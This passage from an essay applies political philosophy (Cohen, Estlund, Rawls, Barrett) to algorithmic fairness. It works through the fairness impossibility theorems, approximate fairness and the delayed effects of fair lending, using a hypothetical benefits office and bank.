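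A follower of Rawls might treat respect as one more good to distribute, since Rawls already includes the social bases of self-respect among such goods. Young rejected this view because respect consists in how people treat each other, so nobody can divide it into shares. The difference matters when developers look for harm. They can count how often a model describes women as beautiful and men as leaders, and compare the rates as they would for demographic parity. But when a system labels a photograph of a black person as an animal, the label is degrading whatever the rates are. Some failures involve both distribution and respect. If voice recognition works badly for speakers of a marginalised language, they get a worse service and find it harder to take part in society as equals.

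Parity of participation is an ideal, but like Anderson's equal standing it does not require a picture of a perfect society. It is also much less definite than a fairness metric, since Fraser holds that no procedure can calculate whether a society has achieved it and that people have to debate this in public. Engelmann and Susser agree, and conclude that designers cannot decide on their own what just recognition requires. A company that releases a new model every few months will usually have to act before that debate is over.

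## Whether a principle must be one that people and institutions can follow

A company that has to act before the debate is over may tell its critics they are asking the impossible. If the company is right, the critics' standard may be mistaken, or it may be sound and every company may fall short of it. Political philosophers face the same choice when someone objects that a theory of justice asks more of people than they will ever do.

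### Cohen on facts and principles

G. A. Cohen, who thought Rawls too realistic, argued in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that the most basic principles of justice do not rest on facts at all. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, goes through the argument. By a principle, Cohen means a general directive about what people ought to do. By a fact, he means any other truth that someone might reasonably offer in support of a principle. He reasons as follows:

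1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes a more basic principle, which a person could go on holding even if the fact turned out to be false.
3. Such explanations cannot go on for ever, so anyone who is clear about her own principles will eventually reach one that rests on no fact.

Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, repeats Cohen's example of promising. Suppose a woman thinks we should keep our promises because people can pursue their projects only if others keep promises to them. This fact about human life supports promise-keeping only if we should help people pursue their projects. If broken promises turned out not to harm anybody's projects, she would lose her reason for keeping promises but could still believe in helping people with their projects. She might defend that belief by saying that people need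 projects to be happy, but she would then be relying on a further principle, that we should help people to be happy.

Cohen did not discuss algorithms, but the same questioning can be applied to a fairness rule. An official might say that the benefits office should not wrongly flag claims from North more often than claims from South, because a flag delays payment for weeks and many claimants have no savings. The delay matters only if the office should not leave people without money when they are not at fault. If flags caused no delay, the official could drop the rule about flags and keep the principle about hardship.

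Cohen contrasts such principles with "rules of regulation", which governments and societies adopt for their effects. Whoever sets a speed limit, for example, should consider how drivers behave and what enforcement costs, and may also care about things other than justice, such as getting people to work on time. Cohen argues that Rawls confused the two. The parties in the original position are choosing rules to live under, so in his view they are not finding out what justice is. He thinks the question for political philosophy is "not what we should do but what we ...".

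Cohen has a reply to people who say that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Someone who gives up a principle only because it is impossible to follow still holds the conditional principle that we ought to follow it if we can. The philosopher David Miller objected that a principle makes sense only if certain facts hold. "Respect people's will", for example, presupposes that people have wills. Cohen answered that "frustrate people's will" presupposes the same fact, so the fact can't be a reason for either principle.

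Mandle doubts that we could justify principles of this kind. People are surest of their moral judgements about creatures like themselves, and Cohen himself was bewildered about what principles would suit beings who lived for only twenty-four hours. The philosopher Tom Hurka replied to Mandle that explaining a truth is different from discovering it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered gravity by watching things fall. Similarly, judgements about ordinary cases could be evidence for a principle that does not depend on them.

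Hurka's reply seems right, but Cohen's argument still concerns only the structure of people's reasons and leaves open what the basic principles are. One of them could be that nobody has to give up more than a little for strangers. Rossi accepts that some principles are independent of facts, but argues that they are too indefinite to settle how we should judge particular political arrangements. He also points out that a theory that avoids facts need not be radical, since people's moral intuitions may favour the way things already are.

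### Estlund on what people will not do

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) defends demanding theories without relying on Cohen's argument. He grants that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, but he denies that a theory of justice is false if human nature ensures that people will never comply with it.

In Estlund's example, Bill dumps his household rubbish by the roadside because it is less trouble than wrapping it up and putting it out for collection. He wishes he had more willpower, but he cannot bring himself to stop because he is so selfish, not because of a phobia or illness. Hardly anyone would say that this releases him from the duty not to dump rubbish. If Nina and Kim are just as selfish and offer the same excuse, they should get the same answer, and the same would be true if every human being were like Bill. Estlund concludes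 that selfishness, however natural, does not cancel a duty. If it did, natural cruelty would cancel the duty not to be cruel.

This depends on what it means to be able to do something. Estlund holds that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. On this account, Bill can keep his rubbish off the road. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, tests such accounts on an imaginary case in which a stranger is drowning among harmless jellyfish, and the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish that prevents him from even trying to help. Phelps would succeed if he tried, so on Estlund's account he can save the stranger, but many people would hesitate to say that he has a duty to.

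Estlund sets phobias and addictions aside but allows that some may cancel duties. He must then explain why a fear that prevents someone from trying can excuse them when deep selfishness cannot. *Which Limitations Block Requirements?* raises a similar problem about limits on what people can understand. Estlund lets a theory of justice ignore limits on people's motives but not limits on their understanding, and the article argues that he has no principled way to separate the two. A theory that ignored both would be too unrealistic to recognise as a theory of justice.

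Bill's case also concerns one man and a small effort, whereas theories of justice are about whole economies. Estlund takes his economic example from the political theorist Joseph Carens. In it, everyone works to earn as much as they can, and the government then taxes and redistributes the money so that all incomes are equal. In a country with a million earners, someone who earns an extra 10,000 keeps one cent of it. If most people would stop making an effort on those terms, a government that introduced the scheme would ruin the country.

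Estlund agrees that the government should not introduce the scheme. But the theory requires a society both to introduce the scheme and to comply with it, and he thinks this requirement can hold even if introducing the scheme without compliance would be wrong. He compares the case to that of Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor has a duty to agree to review a book and then write the review. If he agrees, he will never write it, so perhaps he should refuse. Even if he refuses, he has failed in his duty to do both.

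Estlund therefore thinks a description of just institutions can be a principle without being a proposal. Proposals are worthless if they ignore how people will behave, but he thinks principles may ignore it. He goes further than Cohen, because his principles can include institutions such as Carens's tax scheme as well as abstract ideas such as equality.

Carens came to think that his scheme was too demanding. It would forbid parents to read bedtime stories to their children unless doing so raised the parents' earnings. Estlund is willing to accept that a duty must not be unreasonably demanding, but he thinks parents are permitted to read the stories because reading to their children is worthwhile, not because they are too weak to give it up.

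Estlund (2019), in *Utopophobia*, adds that understanding justice can be valuable even if nobody will ever achieve it. He says that a principle must be within a society's power but need not be realistic, while a proposal must be realistic. Southwood, in *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction*, argues that these claims do not fit together as they stand, because Estlund's account of how principles differ from proposals cannot support both. A proposal is a piece of advice, so it can be a mistake to make one even when its content is true, as when telling a teenager to clean his room makes him less likely to do it.

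### Farrelly on principles that ignore costs

In *Justice in Ideal Theory*, Farrelly (2007) thinks that ideal theory has impoverished liberal egalitarianism, the family of theories to which Rawls's belongs. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Farrelly says that a theory of justice has to guide what we do together, and that it fails if a society sets out to follow its conclusions and does not become noticeably more just.

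He illustrates this with a parody. Dave, an aviation expert, has to find the principles for a new London airport. To keep things simple, he assumes good weather, no terrorists, no mechanical faults, no foreign flights and no disabled passengers. He then imagines passengers behind a veil of ignorance choosing three principles, in strict order of priority: equal safety for all, an equal chance of leaving on time, and the fastest possible delivery of the last bags. The planners can't use these principles, because they need to know how much delay and expense to accept for a little more safety, and Dave has assumed away most of what makes that decision difficult.

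Farrelly thinks Rawls makes the same mistake when he ranks liberty above everything else. Protecting liberty costs money, and Farrelly cites the US federal budget for 2002, which included $18.6 billion for justice and $327.8 billion for defence. A government could always make people a little safer from crime or wrongful arrest by spending more on police, courts and supervision of the police. If liberty always came first, there might never be anything left for schools. Farrelly calls the principle "impotent" because it does not specify how much protection is enough.

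Rawls can reply that he restricts the strict ranking to societies in favourable conditions, and that he forbids governments to trade basic liberties for wealth without requiring them to spend without limit on the police. But even a rich and law-abiding society has to decide how much to spend on courts and medicine. Rawls first works out his principles for people in normal health, and leaves illness to legislators who will know how common each disease is and what treatment costs. Farrelly objects that those legislators will still need a standard for deciding how much to spend, and that principles for a society without sick people will not supply one.

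These are good objections to using Rawls's principles as a guide to budgets. They are weaker against Estlund, who agrees that proposals must take account of costs. To refute him, Farrelly must also show that a theory of justice fails if it cannot guide action. His own test makes this hard to defend, because someone must already know what justice is to judge whether a society has become noticeably more just, and the test cannot provide that knowledge.

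### Rawls's realistic utopia

Rawls takes a position between Estlund and Farrelly. In a passage of *The Law of Peoples* that Farrelly quotes, he calls political philosophy "realistically utopian" when it extends what people ordinarily think politics can achieve. Rawls follows Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who proposed to take people as they are and laws as they might be. For Rawls, "as they are" includes what people could become if they grew up under just institutions, so their present behaviour does not determine whether they could follow a principle.

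The main test is stability, which requires that people who grow up under just institutions come to want to maintain them. Rawls wants them to comply because they think the terms are fair, so a truce that each side would break as soon as it became stronger does not count as stable in his sense.

Carens's tax scheme shows where Rawls and Estlund disagree. Rawls would ask whether children raised under the scheme would grow up wanting to work hard for an equal share. Carens thought they might, with the right upbringing. If they would not, Rawls would reject the scheme as an account of justice, whereas Estlund would say only that nobody should introduce it.

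Rawls's theory can therefore be unrealistic in its assumptions but realistic in its demands. Southwood points out that these are separate matters. Rawls assumes that everyone complies, which is false, but he wants principles that people could comply with. A theorist could do the opposite, describing present society accurately and then demanding something that nobody can achieve.

The stability test is hard to apply because no country has tried most of the institutions in question. Farrelly complains that ideal theorists think they can easily tell what the best foreseeable conditions are. The complaint is unfair to the idea of stability, but it is a reasonable warning against applying it confidently. In 1800 many educated people would have said that women could never take an equal part in politics, and their evidence came from societies that had excluded women.

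### Four meanings of "can"

People who argue about whether a principle is workable often have different meanings of "can" in mind. Four of them matter here:

- **Logically possible.** The demand contains no contradiction. Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack is possible in this sense, although nobody has the ability to do it on request.
- **Within human ability.** People would tend to succeed if they tried and kept trying. This is Estlund's sense, and on his account Bill can keep his rubbish off the road.
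- **Reachable from here.** People could get there with the money, technology, institutions and motives they have now. Southwood attributes the most developed account of this kind to David Wiens. A poor country may be unable to build a good health service this year, though human beings are able to run one.
- **Likely.** People will in fact do it. Estlund observes that it is easy to dance like a chicken in front of your boss, and that you almost certainly never will.

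Some philosophers call something feasible only if people can achieve it without undue sacrifice. Southwood thinks this confuses two questions. A government whose every option is terrible still has to choose one, so it cannot refuse to consider an option merely because it requires great sacrifice. He also notes that people call something infeasible when they mean something narrower. For instance, they may say that an economy without net carbon emissions is infeasible when they mean that it is infeasible without more expensive petrol. A company that says it cannot make its system fair may similarly mean that it cannot do so at the present price.

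Which meaning of "can follow" matters depends on what the principle is used for. Southwood suggests that feasibility limits the claims we use to decide what to do, but not the claims we use to criticise. His example is the demand that Australia close its offshore centres for asylum seekers this week. If closing them takes months, a minister planning the week cannot act on the demand, but critics can still use it to hold Australia to account.

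Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, replies that blame also depends on feasibility, though often on what was feasible earlier. A man who burns a rare book he borrowed can no longer return it, but we blame him because he could have chosen not to burn it. Carey thinks judgements of feasibility help people decide which options to discuss, whom to blame, what to expect and which option to prefer. He seems right about the borrowed book, and the point matters for organisations that say they lack the data to check their systems.

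### Standards, specifications and legal duties

A fairness criterion for an algorithm can be a standard for judging the system, a specification that developers must meet, or a legal duty that a court enforces. None of the philosophers above was writing about fairness criteria, so the rest of this argument applies their distinctions to a new case.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp come close to separating a standard from a specification. In lending, they care about how a loan affects the borrower's finances. They still want statistical metrics, partly because developers have methods for building them into a system's training and would find it harder to train the system directly on its financial effects on people. In Cohen's terms, which they do not use, the metric is then a rule of regulation.

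A standard for judging does not have to be workable. An auditor can say that a model treats people in North unfairly even if nobody knows how to build a better one. That lack of knowledge would be a reason not to blame the developers, and it might be a reason to stop using models for the task.

A specification has to be achievable under present conditions, because developers need to be able to tell, with the data and time they have, whether they have met it. A legal duty must meet further conditions. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a system of rules fails as law if it commands the impossible. People subject to a legal duty must also know in advance what it requires, and a court must be able to tell whether they complied. Lawmakers should also consider whether firms are likely to comply, since a rule that most firms will evade may penalise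 only the honest ones. But a legislature can change what is workable, for example by requiring firms to keep records, and it can require an effort to meet a standard when requiring success would be unreasonable.

### What an office can measure

Many organisations do not know which groups people belong to. American lenders generally may not ask credit card applicants about their race, although mortgage lenders must collect this information. If a card company refuses black applicants more often, the gap exists even if nobody has measured it, and the standard still applies. But an instruction to equalise approval rates by race is useless to developers who have no data on race.

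They could estimate race from surnames and addresses, as American regulators have sometimes done, but the errors would hide part of the gap. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and a fifth of the people on each estimated list belong to the other group. If these errors are unrelated to who gets approved, the lists will show rates of 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Carey's point about blame applies here, because a firm that could lawfully have collected the data and chose not to has a poor excuse for not knowing about the gap.

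Sometimes nobody observes the true outcome. Suppose officials in the benefits office check only the claims that the model flags. In North they find that 160 of the 320 flagged claims are correct, so the office knows that half of its flags there are right. To find the false positive rate, it has to divide those 160 by all the correct claims in North, including any among the 680 unflagged claims, which nobody has checked. If all 680 are correct, the rate is 160 out of 840, or 19%. If half of them contain errors, it is 160 out of 500, or 32%.

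The office can therefore check predictive parity from its ordinary work, but not equalised odds. This is a good reason to put predictive parity in a specification, but it does not show that fairness consists in predictive parity. An office that concluded otherwise would be making the mistake Cohen accused Rawls of making.

The office could also make the other criterion measurable by checking a random sample of unflagged claims. If 6 in every 100 contained errors, it would estimate that the model had missed about 41 such claims and that the false positive rate was about 20%. A bank could do the equivalent by lending to some people whom its model would refuse. "We cannot know" here means that finding out would lose the bank money and leave some of those borrowers with debts they could not pay.

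Even when the data are complete, a small group's measured error rate can vary widely by chance. Suppose the model wrongly flags each correct claim from a small language group with a probability of 10%, and the group submits 40 correct claims a year. By chance alone, the measured rate will be more than five points away from 10% in nearly one year out of five. With 900 correct claims a year, it would stay between 8% and 12% in about nineteen years out of twenty. A law that fined the office for every deviation of more than five points would therefore often punish it for bad luck. The office could, however, follow a law that required it to combine several years' figures and investigate if a gap persisted.

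### Language models without a single decision

The statistical criteria can be applied only where there is a decision, such as a flag, and a list of the people it concerns. But a general-purpose language model may be used to draft job applications, explain test results and correct computer code for people whose backgrounds are unknown. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025) that the usual technical ideas of fairness either do not extend to such models or are intractable in practice. One of these ideas is to withhold information about group membership from the model. However, ordinary writing is full of names, dialects and life stories that can reveal it, and a model needs much of this material to be useful.

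The title's "impossibility" covers two different obstacles. The first is that demographic parity does not apply when there is no decision to compare between groups, so it would be odd to say that the model had failed to meet it. The second is the number of cases. With ten personal characteristics of three values each, there are 59,049 kinds of user, and testing each kind in a hundred uses would take about 5.9 million comparisons. The demand makes sense here, but nobody can confirm that a model has fully met it. In Estlund's terms, though the paper does not put it this way, the second obstacle is an objection to a proposal for certifying models as fair, not to the principle that they should treat people fairly.

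Anthis and colleagues still recommend testing models in particular contexts, holding developers responsible, and involving the people whom the models affect. Publishing every available figure would not be enough, because someone has to decide which figures matter for the use in question, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say of fairness reports in general.

A particular use of a general model often supplies the decision, the group of people and the purpose that the model itself lacks. For example, an employer who has a language model rank job applications can submit each application twice, changing only the name, and see whether the ranking changes. This test does not require anyone to record the applicants' race or to know who would have done the job well. It will not detect every kind of unfairness, since a model that ignores names may still favour applicants from expensive schools. But a regulator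 could reasonably require it now, without waiting for a measure of fairness that covers everything the model does.

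## Whether a system closer to the ideal is a fairer one

Suppose the employer runs the test with changed names and finds that the name alters the ranking of 8% of applications. The developers adjust the model, and the figure falls to 2%. The model is now closer to the ideal in which names make no difference, but using that ideal as a benchmark for fairness can be misleading. The original model might also have marked down people who had taken career breaks, most of them mothers, and partly made up for this with a bonus for women's names. If the developers removed only the bonus, the model would do better on the name test, but women would rank lower than before.

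### The theorem of second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result about this problem, the theorem of second best. An economy must satisfy several conditions to be as efficient as possible. According to the theorem, if it cannot satisfy one of them, satisfying all the others is generally no longer the best it can do. An arrangement that meets more of the conditions is also not necessarily better than one that meets fewer.

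In a hypothetical case, one factory makes all of a country's dye and pollutes a river. In an efficient market, it would have competitors and pay for the pollution. Making each tonne costs 20 and does 30 worth of damage to the river, and customers will buy Q tonnes at a price of 100 − Q. The factory makes the most profit by selling 40 tonnes at 60. If the government breaks up the monopoly but cannot make anyone pay for the pollution, competition pushes the price down to 20 and customers buy 80 tonnes. The country's net gain is what the dye is worth to customers minus the cost of making it and the damage to the river. It is 1,200 under the monopoly but only 800 under competition, because the monopoly limited production and therefore pollution.

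Making a society resemble a perfectly just one in some respect can make it less just. In a perfectly just society where everyone followed the rules, nobody would suffer crime or discrimination, so nobody would need compensation for them. A government that abolished such compensation today would make its society more like the perfect one in that respect, but victims would go uncompensated.

Getting closer to the ideal can still make things better. The theorem matters where the parts of an arrangement interact, as the monopoly and the pollution do. If guards torture prisoners in two prisons, stopping the torture in one is an improvement whatever happens in the other. But a reformer who knows only that a change brings society closer to the ideal does not know whether it is an improvement.

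### Barrett's dilemma for the benchmark

Rawls says that existing institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart from the ideal without sufficient reason. Jacob Barrett considers a rule of this kind, under which a society is more just the closer it is to the ideal. He compares it to the rule for a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest, where a judge who has never seen Chaplin cannot rank the contestants. Barrett accepts that defenders of the ideal do not think people are as helpless as that judge, since anyone can see that abolishing slavery makes a society more just. They claim that distance from the ideal explains why such judgements are true, and that a systematic theory must therefore describe the ideal first.

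Barrett replies with a dilemma about how to measure distance from the ideal. If we measure it by resemblance, such as how many institutions a society shares with the ideal one, we get the wrong answer about compensation. If we measure it by something that matters to justice in itself, such as the amount of oppression, we get better answers, but we can then compare two societies directly. It adds nothing to say that the less oppressive one is also closer to a society without oppression.

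He finds the same redundancy in how theorists choose an ideal. They presumably compare several candidates by how well each realises freedom, equality and other basic values. If so, they could use the same values to compare actual societies, without identifying the best possible one.

One reply is that critics have described the ideal wrongly. The philosopher Ben Laurence thinks a just society is like a body with a good immune system, which still gets infections but fights them off. Such a society would have courts and compensation, so a country that kept them would not be departing from the ideal. This answers the critics' example, but a society where a few people commit injustices and the courts correct them still seems less just than one where nobody commits any.

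A defender could also look for a value that has a right amount, so that both more and less of it would be unjust. Barrett says he has never come across a plausible principle of this kind. Punishment seems to fit, since a thief who deserves one year in prison suffers an injustice if she gets five, and perhaps her victim does if she gets none. But a judge who knows what the thief deserves can compare the sentences without picturing a perfectly just society, so the example does not show that we need such a society as a benchmark.

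Barrett accepts a more modest claim, that imagining an ideal society can help us test our standards for comparing societies. If we are confident that race would have no effect on people's prospects in a just society, any such standard has to agree with that judgement. Imagining full compliance can also make a principle's implications easier to see. Barrett adds that descriptions of terrible societies test our standards in the same way, so he sees nothing special about the ideal. He seems right about the benchmark, at least until somebody produces a measure that avoids his dilemma.

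A similar objection applies to a fairness metric that measures the gap between two groups. The benefits office could close the gap in false positive rates by levelling down, since flagging another 100 correct claims in South would raise the rate there to North's 20%. If the concern is that people who made no mistake come under suspicion, the office can count those people directly. Measuring the gap does not settle whether the office should also care how those people are divided between the districts.

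### Why the criteria conflict

A system may also be unable to approach the ideal in one respect without moving away from it in another. Researchers proved this about fairness criteria during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people will reoffend and that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, black and white people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so the tool treated them alike by predictive parity, the measure its defenders relied on. ProPublica was comparing error rates, as equalised odds does.

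The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the two are connected. In a group of n people with base rate p, let t be the true positive rate and v the precision.

1. The system correctly flags t × p × n people.
2. They make up a share v of everyone it flags, so it flags t × p × n / v people altogether.
3. The number it flags wrongly is therefore t × p × n × (1 − v) / v.
4. The group contains (1 − p) × n people without the predicted feature, and dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

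false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

In the benefits office, precision is 50% and the true positive rate is 80% in both districts. North has a base rate of 20%, so the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 20%. South has a base rate of 10%, so its false positive rate is 0.111 × 1 × 0.8 = 8.9%. The difference comes entirely from the base rates.

The office has to break one of the criteria, but it can choose which. It could lower North's false positive rate to 8.9% by flagging fewer claims there. To keep half of the flags correct, though, the model could catch only 36% of North's errors, missing 129 instead of 40, and the true positive rates would then be unequal. A better model for North might still catch 80% of the errors with fewer wrong flags, but its precision would have to rise to 69%, so a flag would no longer be equally likely to be correct in both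 districts.

The formula allows two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the false positive rates need not differ. If precision is 100%, both false positive rates are zero. With predictive parity in the sense used here, the second exception does not require perfect prediction, although writers usually describe it that way. A model that flagged only claims with sums that do not add up might miss a fifth of the errors in each district but never flag a correct claim. It would still satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity.

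Perfect prediction really is necessary to meet all three conditions in a related theorem by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan about systems that give each person a probability. The first condition is that scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the predicted feature. The second is that people who have the feature should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it should too.

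In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score of members who have the feature and y is the average score of those who don't, then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation with the same x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, so the system would have to give a score of 1 to everyone who has the feature and 0 to everyone who doesn't.

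### Changing the form instead of the model

Suppose the office discovers that claimants in North have been using an old form with a confusing question about rent. It simplifies the form, and the number of claims with errors falls from 200 to 100. If the model still catches 80% of the errors and half of its flags are still correct, it now flags 160 claims in North, 80 of them wrongly, the same numbers as in South. Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity then all hold.

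Equal base rates make this possible but do not guarantee it. If the model still flagged a fifth of the correct claims in North, or 180 claims, only 31% of its flags there would be correct. The office would probably have to adjust the model as well as the form.

Fazelpour and Lipton argue that the impossibility theorems show only that one decision-maker cannot end every disparity through its predictions alone, not that fairness is impossible. The decision-maker controls only the predictions. Many other people and institutions have shaped the rest, including how often each group has the predicted feature. They also think the theorems expose a gap in the ideal approach. If matching the ideal in one respect takes us further from it in another, we need some other basis for deciding which discrepancy matters.

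The part about control seems right, but it is more useful to an office that can change its forms than to a bank that cannot change its applicants' wages. Fazelpour and Lipton go further and call the theorems a "frank confirmation" that we do not live in an ideal world. The mathematics does not support that, because it requires only that base rates differ, which can happen without any injustice. Breast cancer would be more common among women than among men even in a perfectly just society. An imperfect test with the same precision and true positive rate for both sexes would still give false alarms to a larger share of healthy women than of healthy men.

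A thought experiment by Brian Hedden supports the same conclusion. People in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and a system predicts each toss from the label. The system seems perfectly fair, but its error rates can differ between the rooms if they contain different mixtures of coins. Hedden concludes that calibration within groups is the only one of the statistical criteria that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. On this view, the theorems do not reveal a conflict within fairness, because fairness does not require the criteria that conflict with calibration.

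Lily Hu disputes this because people belong to many groups at once. A system calibrated for black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group unless it is perfectly accurate, so a score cannot mean the same thing for everyone. Hu and Ben Green had argued in 2018 that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

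Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King look instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which they take as evidence of how much a decision-maker cares about each group. In the original benefits office this ratio is 160 to 40 in North and 80 to 20 in South, or four to one in both. Two groups with the same precision and the same true positive rate always have the same ratio, because the base rate cancels out. By this standard the office shows no sign of caring less about North, even though it wrongly flags a much larger share of North's correct claims.

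This is a disagreement about what a claimant may complain of, and no theorem can settle it. A woman in North who filled in her form correctly may reasonably object that her risk of suspicion is more than twice as high as it would be in South. The office can answer that it balanced the two kinds of mistake the same way everywhere, but that answer is weaker if the office's own form caused the extra errors.

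### Getting close on every criterion

The theorems concern exact equality, which practitioners seldom demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They worked out which combinations of rates remain possible when each may differ slightly between groups, and tested this on five real datasets. They found that many models could come close to equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision at the same time, even when base rates differed moderately. This was often easier when the decision-maker could select only a few people, for example for loans or job interviews.

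Chouldechova's formula helps explain this. In the benefits office, the false positive rates differ by 11.1 points. If the office had staff to check only a few claims, and the model caught 20% of the errors instead of 80% at the same precision, the rates would be 5% and 2.2%, a gap of 2.8 points. Spreading the inequality over several criteria also narrows the gap. Suppose precision is 55% in North and 45% in South, and the true positive rates are 75% and 85%. The false positive rates are then 15.3% and 11.5%, less than four points apart.

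But a gap that is small in percentage points can be large in relative terms. If precision and the true positive rate are equal across the two districts, a correct claim from North is 2.25 times as likely to be flagged as one from South, however few claims the office checks. Even a margin of three points would permit this disparity.

Kleinberg and his co-authors had already proved that their conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. This is compatible with the findings of Bell and colleagues, because whether the conditions can hold together depends on how loosely one reads "approximately". *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that post-processes a model's outputs to bring it as near as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity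 together. In the paper's experiments, this reduced performance only slightly. The theorems therefore give an organisation little excuse for not trying to reduce its disparities.

Nevertheless, the best way to satisfy a fairness criterion can be perverse. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) examines which decision rules, whatever technique produces them, give the best possible combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision-maker. For a wide range of metrics, the best rules set a separate cut-off for each group on people's probability of success. But under some metrics the cut-off is an upper limit, so the rule rejects the people most likely to succeed and accepts others from the same group who are less likely to.

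That can happen under predictive parity, as in the following invented example. A bank earns 2 on each loan that is repaid and loses 3 on each default, so on average it profits from lending to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 60%.

| | Applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, strong applicants | 100 | 95% |
| Group 1, weaker applicants | 100 | 65% |
| Group 2 | 1,000 | 65% |

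Without a fairness rule, the bank would lend to all 1,200 applicants. Predictive parity requires the same share of borrowers to repay in each group, and no selection from group 2 has an expected repayment rate above 65%. The bank can therefore comply by refusing its 100 best applicants and lending to everyone else, for an expected profit of 275, compared with 200 if it refused everyone in group 2 instead. Refusing the best applicants satisfies predictive parity but benefits nobody in group 2.

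### What a loan does to the borrower

All these comparisons describe a system at one moment, but its decisions also change the people it will judge later. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether fairness criteria help a disadvantaged group after one round of these effects. In their model, a bank chooses a minimum credit score for each of two groups. Customers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default.

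They assumed that repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. For a borrower who repays with probability r, the expected change is

75 × r − 150 × (1 − r) = 225 × r − 150,

which is positive only if r is above two in three. A borrower with an even chance of repaying can expect to lose 37.5 points.

The bank needs better odds than the borrower does, because a default costs it much more than a repaid loan earns. If it loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment, it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. So a bank that only wants profit refuses people whose repayment probability is between 67% and 80%, even though a loan would probably raise their scores. Lending to some of them would help their group. But if the bank goes on to lend to people below 67%, each further loan lowers the group's average score, and eventually the group is worse off than if nobody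 in it had borrowed.

Liu and colleagues tested where common criteria fall on this curve using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. They compared black and non-Hispanic white borrowers. When the bank stood to lose four times what it could gain on a loan, demographic parity, which requires lending to both groups at equal rates, led it to lend so much to black applicants that their average score fell. Equal true positive rates had nearly the same effect on their scores as pure profit-seeking, and neither policy lowered the average. When the bank stood to lose ten times what it could gain, none of the policies lowered the average. The bank is then more selective with everyone, so equal lending rates do not require it to accept applicants with scores as low.

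They also proved that no criterion is best in every setting. Demographic parity is more likely to do harm through too much lending if the disadvantaged group is small, since the bank then sets the common lending rate mainly to suit the larger group. Equal true positive rates can instead make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. If the bank underestimates how many members of that group would repay, the case for either criterion is stronger, because the bank was already lending them too little.

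Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could aim directly at raising the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on how much profit it gives up. This is much like Barrett's advice to measure what matters instead of the distance from an ideal. The bank would have to predict how loans affect people, and the model does this crudely. It assumes, for example, that refusing someone a loan has no effect on their score, although a refusal may leave them without a car and then without a job. The credit scores and repayment records are real, but the 75- and 150-point changes in score are assumptions.

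Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a lender would have done better by giving fairness more weight. In their model, a lender uses past data to choose a policy that balances its own losses against fairness. The policy then changes the applicants, and the lender has to apply the same policy to them when they return. A policy that looked like a reasonable compromise on the old data may then be worse than one that gave fairness more weight, whether on the lender's losses, on fairness, or on both, and better on neither.

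In the 2018 model, for example, lending to one more person at the bank's break-even point of 80% costs it nothing on average. But the loan raises that person's expected score by 30 points, so they will probably come back as a better customer. A bank that looks only at today's figures overlooks this gain and lends too little. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that if fairness means doing as well as possible by the worse-off group, such a gain is enough to make every small weight on fairness a mistake. If fairness means equality between the groups, the lender may accept fewer people from the better-off group, and the gain must also outweigh the resulting loss. With credit-score data, they found that small weights on fairness were a mistake for a lender whose costs come only from the loans it makes.

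However, what benefits the lender does not always benefit the borrowers. If the lender judges itself by accuracy, its results can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy. Someone with a 50% chance of repaying is hard to classify. If a default reduces that chance to 10%, the lender can refuse them and be right 90% of the time.

Other recent simulations also suggest that one adjustment for fairness is not enough. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), which used artificial data, gaps in credit scores between groups persisted even under the fair models. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the problem that a bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Fairness methods that ignored this did not correct unfairness in the population as a whole.

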